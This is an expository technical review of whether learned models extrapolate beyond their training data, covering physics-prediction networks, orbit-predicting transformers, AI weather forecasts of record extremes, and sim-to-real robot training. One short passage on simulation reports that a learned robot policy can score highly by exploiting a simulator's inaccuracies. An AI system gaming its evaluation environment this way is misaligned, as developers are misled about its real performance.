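The score also mixes several kinds of error. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so a model that receives only one may have to guess the speed, however well it has learned the physics. If an event could go several ways, a physically possible continuation can score badly because it differs from the recorded one. Scaling the score by the difference between two real takes allows for some of this variation, but two takes cannot cover every possible outcome.

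### Building motion into the network

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, took a different approach to the simulated balls. Their method, Latent Dynamics Reasoning, leaves most of the prediction to fixed arithmetic. One part of the network converts each of the three opening frames into a list of positions and widths, which describe where features of the image are and how far they extend. The method then works as follows:

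1. Subtract successive positions to get two velocities, and subtract those to get an acceleration.
2. Use a small network to predict the change in acceleration from an earlier position and velocity, and add that change.
3. Add the new acceleration to the velocity, and the new velocity to the position.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for each new frame.

The widths go through the same steps. Another part of the network draws each new frame by warping the third opening frame so that its features move to the predicted places.

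Suppose the first three positions of a falling ball are 0, 1 and 4. The velocities are 1 and 3, and the acceleration is 2. If the small network predicts no change in acceleration, the next velocities are 5, 7 and 9, and the next positions are 9, 16 and 25. At step ten the predicted position is 100, which is correct for the parabola, whereas the three-unit ReLU network predicted 44. The correct change in acceleration is zero at every speed, so the small network did not have to extrapolate.

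Li and colleagues trained both their network and a diffusion model like the smallest one in Kang and colleagues' study. They used five tasks, which were the original three, a ball bouncing on the ground, and a moving ball that grows or shrinks. The table gives the gap, their term for the difference between the average position errors inside and outside the training range. It also includes two ablations, versions of the method with one component replaced. One predicts the next change in the positions and widths directly instead of calculating it from velocity and acceleration. The other keeps that calculation but applies it to ordinary compressed images.

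| Task | Diffusion model | Without fixed motion steps | Without positions and widths | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.624 | 0.232 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Sideways motion with falling | 0.383 | 0.057 | 0.146 | 0.009 |
| Growing or shrinking | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.006 |
| Bouncing | 0.179 | 0.346 | 0.110 | 0.018 |
| Collision | 0.134 | 0.201 | 0.057 | 0.027 |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.168 | 0.090 | 0.013 |

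The full method also had a lower average error within the training range, 0.044 against the diffusion model's 0.069, with about one twenty-sixth as many parameters. Both components contributed to the result. A small gap between the errors inside and outside the training range does not always mean better predictions. On the growing and shrinking ball, the version without fixed motion steps had a slightly smaller gap than the full method only because it was worse in both ranges. When one network had to learn all five tasks, that version failed even within the training range, for instance by pulling a ball downwards when it should have moved horizontally.

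One objection is that the designers supplied the physics. Acceleration never changes in the constant-speed and falling tasks, so a method that carries acceleration forward is right without learning any law. The table supports this objection. The method's gap is about 200 times smaller than the diffusion model's at constant speed, but only five times smaller in collisions, where the small network has to predict what happens on impact. The collision result is still a large improvement, and it better indicates what the learned part contributes.

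Air resistance would be a harder test because it changes the table-tennis ball's acceleration by an amount that depends on the ball's speed. At unfamiliar speeds, the small network would have to extrapolate too, and would face the same difficulty as any other network.

Li and colleagues argue that the fixed steps do not assume any particular law of motion. This is partly right, because the method measures acceleration from the first three frames instead of learning it. For a ball on the Moon, it would measure the weaker gravity in those frames, and the fixed steps would carry that value forward. In principle, the method could handle a changed mechanism that never occurred in training, as long as the change showed up in the first three frames. Li and colleagues did not test this.

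The method requires very precise measurements. If the middle position is wrong by 0.001 units, about a fortieth of a pixel at the higher of the two resolutions tested, the error grows to about 0.9 units by the last frame unless the small network corrects it. Training on whole predicted clips probably helps the network reach this precision, but real cameras and cluttered scenes would make it harder to achieve. This need for precision may also explain why the method's advantage depends on resolution. With one network for all five tasks, its average gap was 28 times smaller than the diffusion model's at the higher resolution and five times smaller at the lower one.

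All the measured results come from simple simulated scenes, with one training run per model. In a few examples, a network that had seen only red balls moving right correctly moved a blue square to the left. It kept the square's colour and shape because it copied them from the opening frames. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this copying, the method may not handle changes in appearance, such as an object changing colour. They also acknowledge that its lists of positions may be too simple for richer scenes.

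Xu and colleagues' theorem predicts that an ordinary network's outputs follow straight lines outside its training range, which usually move away from the training average. Li and colleagues, however, cite Xu and colleagues for the idea that the outputs drift back towards that average. Kang and colleagues separately observed such a drift in diffusion models, but the theorem does not explain it.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

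The transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* predicted orbits well but forces badly. It had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. On simulated solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

For the force test, the researchers trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the test on 10,000 other systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law its predictions implied. In one of the five samples they tested, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so distance had no effect. Such formulas are better understood as descriptions of bad predictions than as laws the network had stored.

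The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which can hardly be inferred from its path. The researchers largely allowed for this possible unfairness in the test. In the first test, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. In the second, they included two true forces from each test system in the training data. For comparison, they also used a simple method that based each prediction on the two most similar training cases. With this method, the formula search found Newton's law in all five samples. However, the simple method had a considerable advantage because it was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and did not have to work out the masses and velocities from the path.

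*From Kepler to Newton* traces part of the failure to the way the transformer received positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers, which were random at the start of training. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Since gravity depends on distance, a distorted map of space makes the force hard to calculate.

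The follow-up used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to past positions during training so the network would learn to recover from small errors. It then looked for the force inside the network by testing whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could reproduce it. Such sums accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force in a network that received the last two positions, compared with about 90% in one that received the last 100. For quantities that describe the shape of the ellipse, the sums were more accurate in the network that received 100 positions.

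This result changes the conclusion of the original study, since a standard transformer can represent Newtonian forces if its inputs are suitable. It does not show that the network can apply them to new problems, because finding a quantity inside a network does not prove the network uses it correctly. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by prediction error alone would pick the one with the poorer representation of force. The researchers suggest that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test it on any.

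The shorter history also works only because every simulated star in the follow-up had the same gravitational pull. In the original study, the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten. A network would have needed at least three positions to work out how strongly each star attracted a planet, so two would not have been enough.

### Systems that can write equations

The results so far concern networks trained on video or trajectories, which must predict pixels, coordinates or forces directly. These results do not apply to systems that can write an equation, run code to test it, and use it to calculate a new case. Such a system could fit d = t² to the first 0.3 seconds of a fall and continue the parabola for as long as needed.

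*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* includes a small experiment with three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around its star and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not say that these values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the models had to return a list of numbers rather than a formula or a program. A program that tried fitting different powers of the distance to the ten known values would quickly find the inverse-square law.

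Being able to write equations changes which laws a system can extend beyond its data. To choose the right law, the system still needs either data that distinguish that law from the others or prior knowledge of effects such as air resistance.

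## Weather forecasting as a test on unprecedented events

Weather forecasting is a less controlled but more demanding test than experiments with simulated balls, where researchers decide what is new. The ERA5 reconstruction provides decades of global data, unprecedented weather occurs every year, and anyone can check a forecast of it within days. Most usefully, a network's forecasts can be compared with those of a model based on the laws of physics. If the physics-based model predicts a storm correctly and a network using similar measurements does not, chaos and poor sensors cannot explain the network's whole error.

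A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies equations for the motion of air and the conservation of mass and energy. It calculates how each box will change over a few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. The same equations apply to weak and strong storms, so the model can produce a storm stronger than any on record. But clouds and gusts are smaller than the boxes, so the model represents them with simplified formulas that modellers have partly tuned to past weather.

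A weather model learned from data usually contains no equations of motion. FourCastNet, an early global weather network, takes in 20 variables at each point of a global grid, about 20 million numbers, and outputs the same variables for six hours later. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs match ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, as closely as possible. To forecast five days ahead, the network runs 20 times, with each output becoming the next input. Such networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than numerical models and are often more accurate on average, but their design doesn't determine how strong an unfamiliar storm can become.

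### Training without strong tropical storms

A gray swan is a physically possible weather event so rare that the record contains none like it. Real ones are too scarce for a controlled experiment, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial ones by removing strong tropical cyclones (also called hurricanes or typhoons) from the record. They trained FourCastNet on the remaining data and tested it on the strongest cyclones of later years.

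Their measure of strength was the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Normal sea-level pressure in the tropics is about 1,010 hectopascals (hPa). They set the cut-off at 988 hPa, roughly the pressure of a Category 3 storm in ERA5. A storm counted as Category 5, the highest category, if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, as it did for 20 storms between 2018 and 2023. The training data covered 1979 to 2015, in five versions:

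| Training data | What is missing | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, slightly too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the data, but no strong tropical storms | About as good as with full data |
| No strong tropical storms | All times with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter of the data | Stall near 980 hPa, or weaken |
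| None in the western Pacific | The same, for that region only | Intensify, often to below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | The same, for that region only | Intensify, often to below 970 hPa |

The random version shows that less data does not explain the failure. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

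When the forecasts started a day before a storm crossed the 988 hPa line, the networks that had seen no strong tropical storms had some success at first, but the predicted intensification then slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts started a day after the crossing, the starting state was outside the training range, and the same networks predicted that the storm would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulated weather was becoming unstable. The predicted weakening is similar to the behaviour of Kang and colleagues' video networks, which sped up slow balls towards the speeds in their training clips.

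This was a large extrapolation. Pressure in the strongest tropical storms left in the training data fell about 22 hPa below a normal 1,010 hPa, while in a Category 5 storm it falls at least 40 hPa below. The networks' forecasts reached drops of about 30 hPa, somewhat beyond their training range. The networks might have handled a smaller extrapolation.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data reached Category 5, though about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened immediately, then slowly recovered to a moderate Category 3. Nothing in the forecasts revealed this error. These networks predicted storm paths about as well as those trained on the full data and were just as accurate on global weather and weaker storms, so standard tests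 would have rated them equally good.

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect the same limit in other networks that learn to predict the next weather state from the current one, but they did not test any. If they are right, networks that generate centuries of artificial weather to estimate how often disasters occur would give unreliable estimates for storms stronger than any in their few decades of training data.

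### Similar pressure in a different kind of storm

The data without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because extratropical cyclones often have pressures that low. Those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Winds in the tropics strengthen markedly as pressure falls below about 1,000 hPa, but very low pressure in the middle latitudes often occurs with light winds. FourCastNet predicts from all its variables together, and the two kinds of storm differ in how those variables combine. Sun and colleagues think this is why the mid-latitude storms did not help the model forecast strong tropical ones.

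Tropical storms in another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong storms from the western Pacific or the North Atlantic predicted intensification for every Category 5 storm in the region left out. In the western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on full data for three of the 13 storms. They did less well on the rest, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from, since the western Pacific accounts for about half of the storms that the researchers removed across the tropics.

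FourCastNet may be able to transfer what it learned between storms that work in the same way, but a simpler explanation based on latitude also fits these results. The two ocean regions lie at the same latitudes, while the storms that did not help were all closer to the poles. A network that had learned a separate pressure limit for each latitude would have given similar results.

Researchers often suggest building physical laws into networks to improve such forecasts. Sun and colleagues therefore checked whether the forecasts obeyed gradient-wind balance, which holds approximately in a tropical cyclone above the lowest part of the atmosphere:

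g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

V is the speed of the wind around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the circular motion and the rotation. Storms in ERA5 obeyed the law, but the forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the network's training data included strong tropical storms. The networks trained on the full data still predicted Category 5 storms fairly well, so breaking this law is probably not why the others did worse, and enforcing it might not help them.

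### What the Dubai forecast shows

The transfer between oceans is an example of translocation, which means learning from similar, equally strong events elsewhere. Sun and colleagues use the term in their study of the 2024 Dubai storm. Five days before the storm, GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, close to the actual 60 and far above the local maximum of 33 in its training data. Even its eight-day forecast reached about 41. FuXi, another weather network, predicted only about 25 millimetres five days ahead, but 44 one day ahead.

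Sun and colleagues calculated GraphCast's effective receptive field, the set of input locations that influence a particular output, to find out whether the model could have learned from the equally wet storms elsewhere in its training data. They worked out how much the predicted rainfall near Dubai six hours ahead would change if each input changed slightly. Nearby inputs mattered most, but places from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific also had some influence. Even sound travels only about 6,500 kilometres in six hours, so the most distant influences cannot be direct physical effects.

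This is weak evidence for translocation, although Sun and colleagues see it as support. The calculation shows which inputs GraphCast uses to predict rain in Dubai, not which past storms it learned from. A network that applied one rule everywhere, using only local inputs, could still transfer what it learned from a storm in Florida to one in Dubai. A wide receptive field might also reflect accidental correlations between distant places, as the researchers acknowledge. A decisive test would retrain GraphCast without the similar storms, as in the FourCastNet experiment, but they considered this too expensive.

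The study found no evidence of extrapolation from weaker storms. It examined the five heaviest rainfall events from extratropical cyclones between 2020 and 2023, each with about 90 to 100 millimetres in twelve hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. These events were rare but within the range of the training data, so a network can underestimate an extreme event for reasons other than its novelty.

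One such reason is smoothing. If a network predicts heavy rain 50 kilometres from where it falls, training penalises it twice, once for the rain in the wrong place and once for the rain it missed. Predicting light rain over the whole area incurs a smaller penalty. FuXi's Dubai forecasts suggest that smoothing matters a great deal. The storm was just as unprecedented one day ahead as five days ahead, but the one-day forecast exceeded the local training maximum by a third.

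### Testing every local record

A forecast of a single storm may succeed or fail by luck. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead collected every local record broken in 2020. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at each of 244,450 land grid points. The weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, with neighbouring points and successive readings counted separately.

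One study compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks predicted wind better. HRES predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the networks at almost all lead times, especially in the first five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

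The networks' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. A forecaster who never predicted above the old record would show the same pattern, because when the temperature beat the record by 5 degrees, the forecast would be at least 5 degrees too low. Zhang and colleagues say the networks behave as if they had a soft cap. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records.

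Judging forecasts only when a record was broken can reward exaggeration. A forecaster who added three degrees to every prediction would do better on heat records but worse on ordinary days. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate. It also had fewer false alarms for the same share of records correctly predicted.

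Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks have a systematic problem with extrapolation. Their design doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they defined each record for one place and one month. A record January temperature in Siberia might be ordinary there in April, or in a warmer region in January. Like the Dubai storm, such an event is outside the local range but within the global range, so a network that was good at translocation could predict it. The benchmark therefore tests translocation at least as much as extrapolation.

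### Comparing an average with a single run

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison with HRES was unfair. The three networks learned by minimising squared error, so they tend to predict an average, while HRES is a single run that can produce extremes an average would smooth out.

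To avoid this mismatch, they compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested the European Centre's physics-based ensemble against those from two networks, GenCast and FGN, the latter of which Google distributes as WeatherNext 2. The test covered temperatures over land in 2022 and again defined records by place and month, but also by time of day. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The figure was 9% to 17% for FGN and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

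FGN's probabilities were also more reliable. Three days ahead, records occurred 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted, but 3% less often than FGN predicted. FGN's error for records, measured by the Brier score, was 24% lower than the ensemble's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

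HRES was hotter than the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of records, so its error on them was much smaller. Both use the same equations, so part of HRES's advantage over the networks could come from being a single run rather than an average. Zhang and colleagues' check on predicted records is harder to explain this way, because a true average should do well on cases selected by its own predictions. But that check covered far fewer cases, and only those that both systems had predicted.

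A standard statistical correction reduced the share of records that exceeded every run of the physics-based ensemble to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the networks. The ensemble's high rate of missed records therefore does not mean that its equations fail in extreme heat. The networks still had better Brier scores. Zhang and colleagues had expected networks with ensembles to face similar difficulties, since they learn from the same historical data. The 2022 results are evidence against this for local heat records, but they do not show what would happen in heat that has no precedent anywhere.

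### Better tracks but weak winds

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues made a similar comparison for tropical cyclones. They turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a probability map and scored the map by its probability density at the storm's actual position. Of 53 storms in 2025, all three systems predicted 41 often enough to compare. FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of those 41 storms, and GenCast did for 78%. In an earlier test on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 scored better than the physics-based ensemble for 68%.

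The test included every storm whose winds reached 64 knots, the threshold for Category 1. These storms were rare, but the test did not select them for being outside the range of the training data, which covered decades of tropical cyclones. Tracks are also a poor test of extrapolation because they depend mainly on large-scale winds, which are not unusual. FourCastNet predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms well even after training without strong tropical storms.

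Strength was harder to predict. FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the average error of the physics-based ensemble stayed below 10%. The underestimates may partly come from the ERA5 training data, in which peak winds are too weak. Both networks were trained further on the European Centre's operational data, which have stronger winds, but their predicted winds remained closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues note that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 caused the errors.

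The networks did preserve the relationship between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between them, which measures how consistently stronger winds accompany lower pressure, was −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 in the operational data. FGN's training scored each variable and location separately, so it must have learned this relationship without being directly rewarded for it. Like HRES on heat records, the physics-based ensemble was better at one part of the problem and worse at another, so it is hard to defend a general claim that either approach is better at extremes.

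### Generating storms that were left out

StormGen comes closer to a test of extrapolation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is designed to create realistic rainstorms for planning flood defences. StormGen takes the first hours of a storm and target properties such as duration and peak rainfall, then uses a diffusion model to generate all the remaining hours at once. The training data came from ten years of hourly rainfall in southeast Texas, as estimated by a US weather model.

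For the main test, Tsao and colleagues withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. StormGen generated 32 versions of each storm from the storm's opening rainfall. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions matched both the real duration and the real peak to within a factor of 1.25. For Harvey, the researchers gave StormGen only one hour of rainfall. The median across 64 versions was 268 millimetres of rain on two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours, compared with 168 millimetres in the reference data.

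This is some evidence that StormGen can go beyond its training data, but its task was easier than FourCastNet's. The researchers set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to predict that an ordinary-looking storm would become one. They also withheld storms based on their combination of duration and peak rainfall, so long, gentle storms and short, intense ones could remain in the training data. Some of the withheld storms may therefore have been new combinations of durations and peak rainfalls within the training range, rather than storms outside that range.

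StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet, as it did for Harvey. That tendency alone would make more of its storms extreme. Researchers could test this by giving it the openings of ordinary storms with the same instructions and counting how many become extreme.

The paper's claim about flood planning has weaker support. The experiment on whether generated storms fill gaps in a short record used altered versions of storms from the weather model in place of StormGen's output. The reported results are also inconsistent. The introduction says that the added storms raised coverage of unseen floods from 60% to 76%, but the results section gives 72.4% and 96.6%.

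### Combining equations with a network

A hybrid model keeps the equations for large-scale motion and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as clouds. The equations might let it produce storms stronger than those in its training data, though the network could still fail in unfamiliar conditions.

*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tests a hybrid called NeuralGCM by raising sea surface temperatures everywhere by up to 4°C. The paper counts increases of 3°C and 4°C as out-of-distribution because natural year-to-year variation rarely exceeds 2°C in most regions. Global temperature and rainfall, and the main winds of the lower atmosphere, responded much as they do in physics-based climate models. Warming at high altitudes and the circulation of the stratosphere differed more. An earlier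 study, which the paper summarises, found that NeuralGCM departed from physical expectations at 4°C of warming.

The models agree on temperature partly because the researchers set the sea temperature, which the air near the surface tends to follow. For much of the ocean, water 4°C warmer can also be found today closer to the equator. Only the warmest tropical seas would be warmer than any in the training data. Nobody has observed a world this warm, so the test shows agreement with other models rather than accuracy.

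Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used NeuralGCM to search for a storm that had never happened. They repeatedly adjusted the starting state of a forecast for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. After 1,000 rounds, the predicted storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Its pressure fell to 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. A higher-resolution version of the model gave 929 hPa from the same starting state.

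NeuralGCM can therefore produce a very intense storm, but there is no real storm to check this one against. The main version's grid points are 2.8 degrees apart, roughly 300 kilometres, which is too far to resolve the core of a hurricane. Its unaltered forecast gave Fiona a pressure of 976 to 990 hPa, when the real value was around 930 to 935. Hakim and Agrawal also tried 1,000 random adjustments of about the same size, and none produced anything close to the storm they had found. They do not estimate how likely such a storm is.

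Neither study withheld strong storms from NeuralGCM's training, so neither shows whether a hybrid would pass the test that FourCastNet failed. Another option is to use a physics-based model to simulate storms stronger than any on record and add them to the training data. Giving more weight to rare events cannot help if the data contain none. Sun and colleagues consider adding simulated storms promising, provided that researchers can insert them into realistic global weather. The network would then depend on how accurately the physics-based model simulates storms that nobody has observed.

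## What training in simulation can and cannot teach

Developers also often train robots in simulators to supply experience that real data lack. Practice with real robots is slow and can break things, while a simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time.

There is a simple argument that such training has a fixed limit:

1. A simulator contains only what its authors put into it, such as equations, shapes and numerical values.
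2. A learner trained only in that simulator receives no other evidence about the world.
3. If the authors left out some fact, the training data would therefore be the same whatever that fact was. The learner can predict its effects only by luck or through a general assumption.

If a simulation leaves out air resistance, a learner trained on a billion simulated table-tennis balls falling 10 metres will predict with increasing confidence that they land at 14 metres per second. A real ball reaches a little over 8. The error comes from the missing air resistance rather than from extrapolation, since the height is within the training range.

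Information theory has an exact version of the argument, the data-processing inequality. Let F be a fact about the world, S the simulator and D the data it generates. If D depends on F only through S, then

I(F; D) ≤ I(F; S)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Running the simulator for longer does not raise the limit.

Developers may build effects into a simulator without identifying them, as when they adjust a simulated gripper until it moves like a real one. Robots also often learn from more than simulation. Many now run vision-language-action models, which build on networks already trained on real images and text. Such a model may have learned from that earlier training that a glass can break, even if no simulated glass does.

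### Consequences that the authors did not foresee

Programmers rarely know everything their programs imply. Someone can write a falling tennis ball's acceleration as g − kv² without noticing that its speed can never exceed √(g/k), about 23 metres per second. A learner that watches long simulated falls will discover this limit. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that training in simulation played a key role in producing drone controllers that beat human racing champions.

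A learner can therefore discover facts that the simulator's programmers did not know, as long as those facts follow from the equations they wrote. If they had left out the term kv², no amount of computation would have revealed the limit on the ball's speed.

Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy, the learned rule that chooses a robot's actions, can do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. Suppose two ways of lifting a cup each work half the time in reality, but the simulator gives one a success rate of 60% and the other 40%. Training will favour the first, and the developer will expect a 60% success rate but get 50%. The more strategies a policy can try, the more likely it is to find one whose simulated success rate is far too high.

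### Where simulators differ from the world

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a robot trained in simulation moves to the real world. Some differences between the two environments do not contribute to it. For example, the wrong wall colour in a simulator does not affect a robot that works by touch.

Some differences come from wrong parameters, when the simulator has the right equation but the wrong mass, friction or motor strength, so the robot pushes too hard or too gently. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) has an arm put objects in a plastic bin, and moving the bin by more than half an inch counts as failure. A simulated bin that was too heavy would hide some failures, because accidental knocks would move it less than they would move the real one. Developers can often correct such errors by measuring the real system.

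Measurement helps less if the simulator lacks a mechanism. Developers could match a simulator without air resistance to a tennis ball dropped from 20 centimetres by slightly weakening its gravity, which looks like drag in a short fall. The simulator would still predict a speed of about 44 metres per second after a fall of 100 metres, nearly twice the real speed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes wrong parameters from missing mechanisms, and notes that an unmodelled deformation requires a better model.

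Simulators often leave out some of what happens when objects touch. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually model contact using rigid shapes that touch at points, or simple springs. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on training a robot hand to grasp using touch, attributes this simplification to the amount of computation that realistic contact requires. Simulators also tend to omit worn joints, warm motors and the drop in a battery's voltage under load, which can make a robot too weak for a movement it practised in simulation. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), careful modelling can often reduce errors in a robot's geometry and joint limits, but errors in friction, contact and deformation are harder to remove.

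Simulated sensors and motors also differ from real ones. A real depth camera may return nothing for a shiny or transparent surface, and its errors depend on distance, motion and lighting. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size instead. Simulated motors often respond without the delay of real ones. A simulator's scoring can also be wrong. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that rewards a robot for pushing a part to the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

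### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how much these differences can mislead someone who evaluates a policy in a simulator. Suppose the policy earns a reward between 0 and R at each step, and a reward t steps ahead counts gᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The value of the policy is its expected total reward with this discount. If the rewards are correct and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most e, the error in the value is at most

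g e R / (1 − g)²

Here e is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any set of next states.

With g = 0.99, e = 0.001 and R = 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the lemma's upper bound on the error in that value is 9.9. An error of 0.001 per step can therefore change the value by almost a tenth of its maximum, because it recurs at every step.

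For example, a robot earns one point for each step that it holds a tray, and future points are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. In the simulator it never drops the tray, so the value is 100. In reality it drops the tray with probability 0.001 at each step and earns nothing afterwards, so the value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that this difference of 9.0 is the largest possible for these numbers. The usual lemma gives 9.9 because it counts further errors after the simulation has already gone wrong. The gap between the two limits grows with e. At e = 0.02, the usual formula gives a limit of 198 on a scale of 100, while the exact limit is 66. Lobel and Parr also consider a policy that is optimal in the simulator. In the real world, it can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice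 the value error, or about 18 points in the tray example.

The lemma requires e to hold for every situation and action. A developer who checks a simulator against recordings of slow, careful grasps has measured e only for those. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for errors averaged over recorded data, which needs an extra term for the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the recordings. The developer needs to know e in the real conditions that the new policy will create, but cannot measure it for conditions that nobody has observed.

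Total variation is also a harsh measure. If the simulator and the world are both deterministic, and the simulator puts a cup a thousandth of a millimetre from its true position, e is 1 and the bound is useless. Other bounds use the distance between predicted and real states, and assume that nearby states lead to nearby states. This assumption works for a cup sliding across a table, but not for one teetering on the edge.

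### Training in many simulated worlds

Domain randomisation is a way to train a robot without knowing exactly what its world is like. Instead of one simulator, the developer uses a large family of them:

1. Build a simulator and calibrate it roughly against the real robot.
2. List the uncertain quantities, such as friction, mass, motor delay and camera position, and choose a range for each.
3. At the start of each practice attempt, draw a value for every quantity without telling the policy what it is.
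4. Train the policy to earn the highest average reward across these draws, usually with a network that has a memory of the attempt so far.
5. Run the policy on the real robot without further training.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used an early version of domain randomization for vision. They trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that, with enough variety in training, the real world would look to the network like one more variation.

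Training on varied textures teaches a network to ignore them, but a robot has to adjust to friction. Suppose it has to push a puck so that it slides half a metre. A puck pushed at speed v slides v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g here is the acceleration due to gravity. The right speed is 1.4 metres per second if μ is 0.2 and 1.98 if μ is 0.4. A policy without memory has to choose one speed for both surfaces. At 1.7 metres per second, the puck slides 74 centimetres on the first and 37 on the second. A policy with memory can try 1.4 metres per second first. If the puck slides only 25 centimetres, μ must be 0.4 on the two surfaces considered here, and the policy can make the next push at 1.98.

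The best reply to the argument about simulator content is that nobody had to know the real friction, because the robot measured it. The robot had learned in simulation how to interpret the measurement.

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove limits on how far a policy trained in simulation falls short of the best possible policy for the real world, assuming the real world is one of the simulated ones. With a finite number of simulated worlds, the total loss over H steps grows at most in proportion to √H, apart from logarithmic factors. For a task 100 times as long, the limit on total loss is therefore about ten times as high, but the limit on loss per step is about a tenth as high. If every two worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the total loss grows no faster than a power of log H.

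The proof uses a policy that first tries informative actions, rules out the worlds that do not fit the results, and then does whatever is best in the one that remains. Suppose this policy loses at most C in every world, compared with the best policy for that world. Domain randomisation produces the policy with the best average, so its total loss across all M worlds is at most MC. No policy can beat the best one for a given world, so none of these losses is negative, and the loss in any single world, including the real one, is also at most MC.

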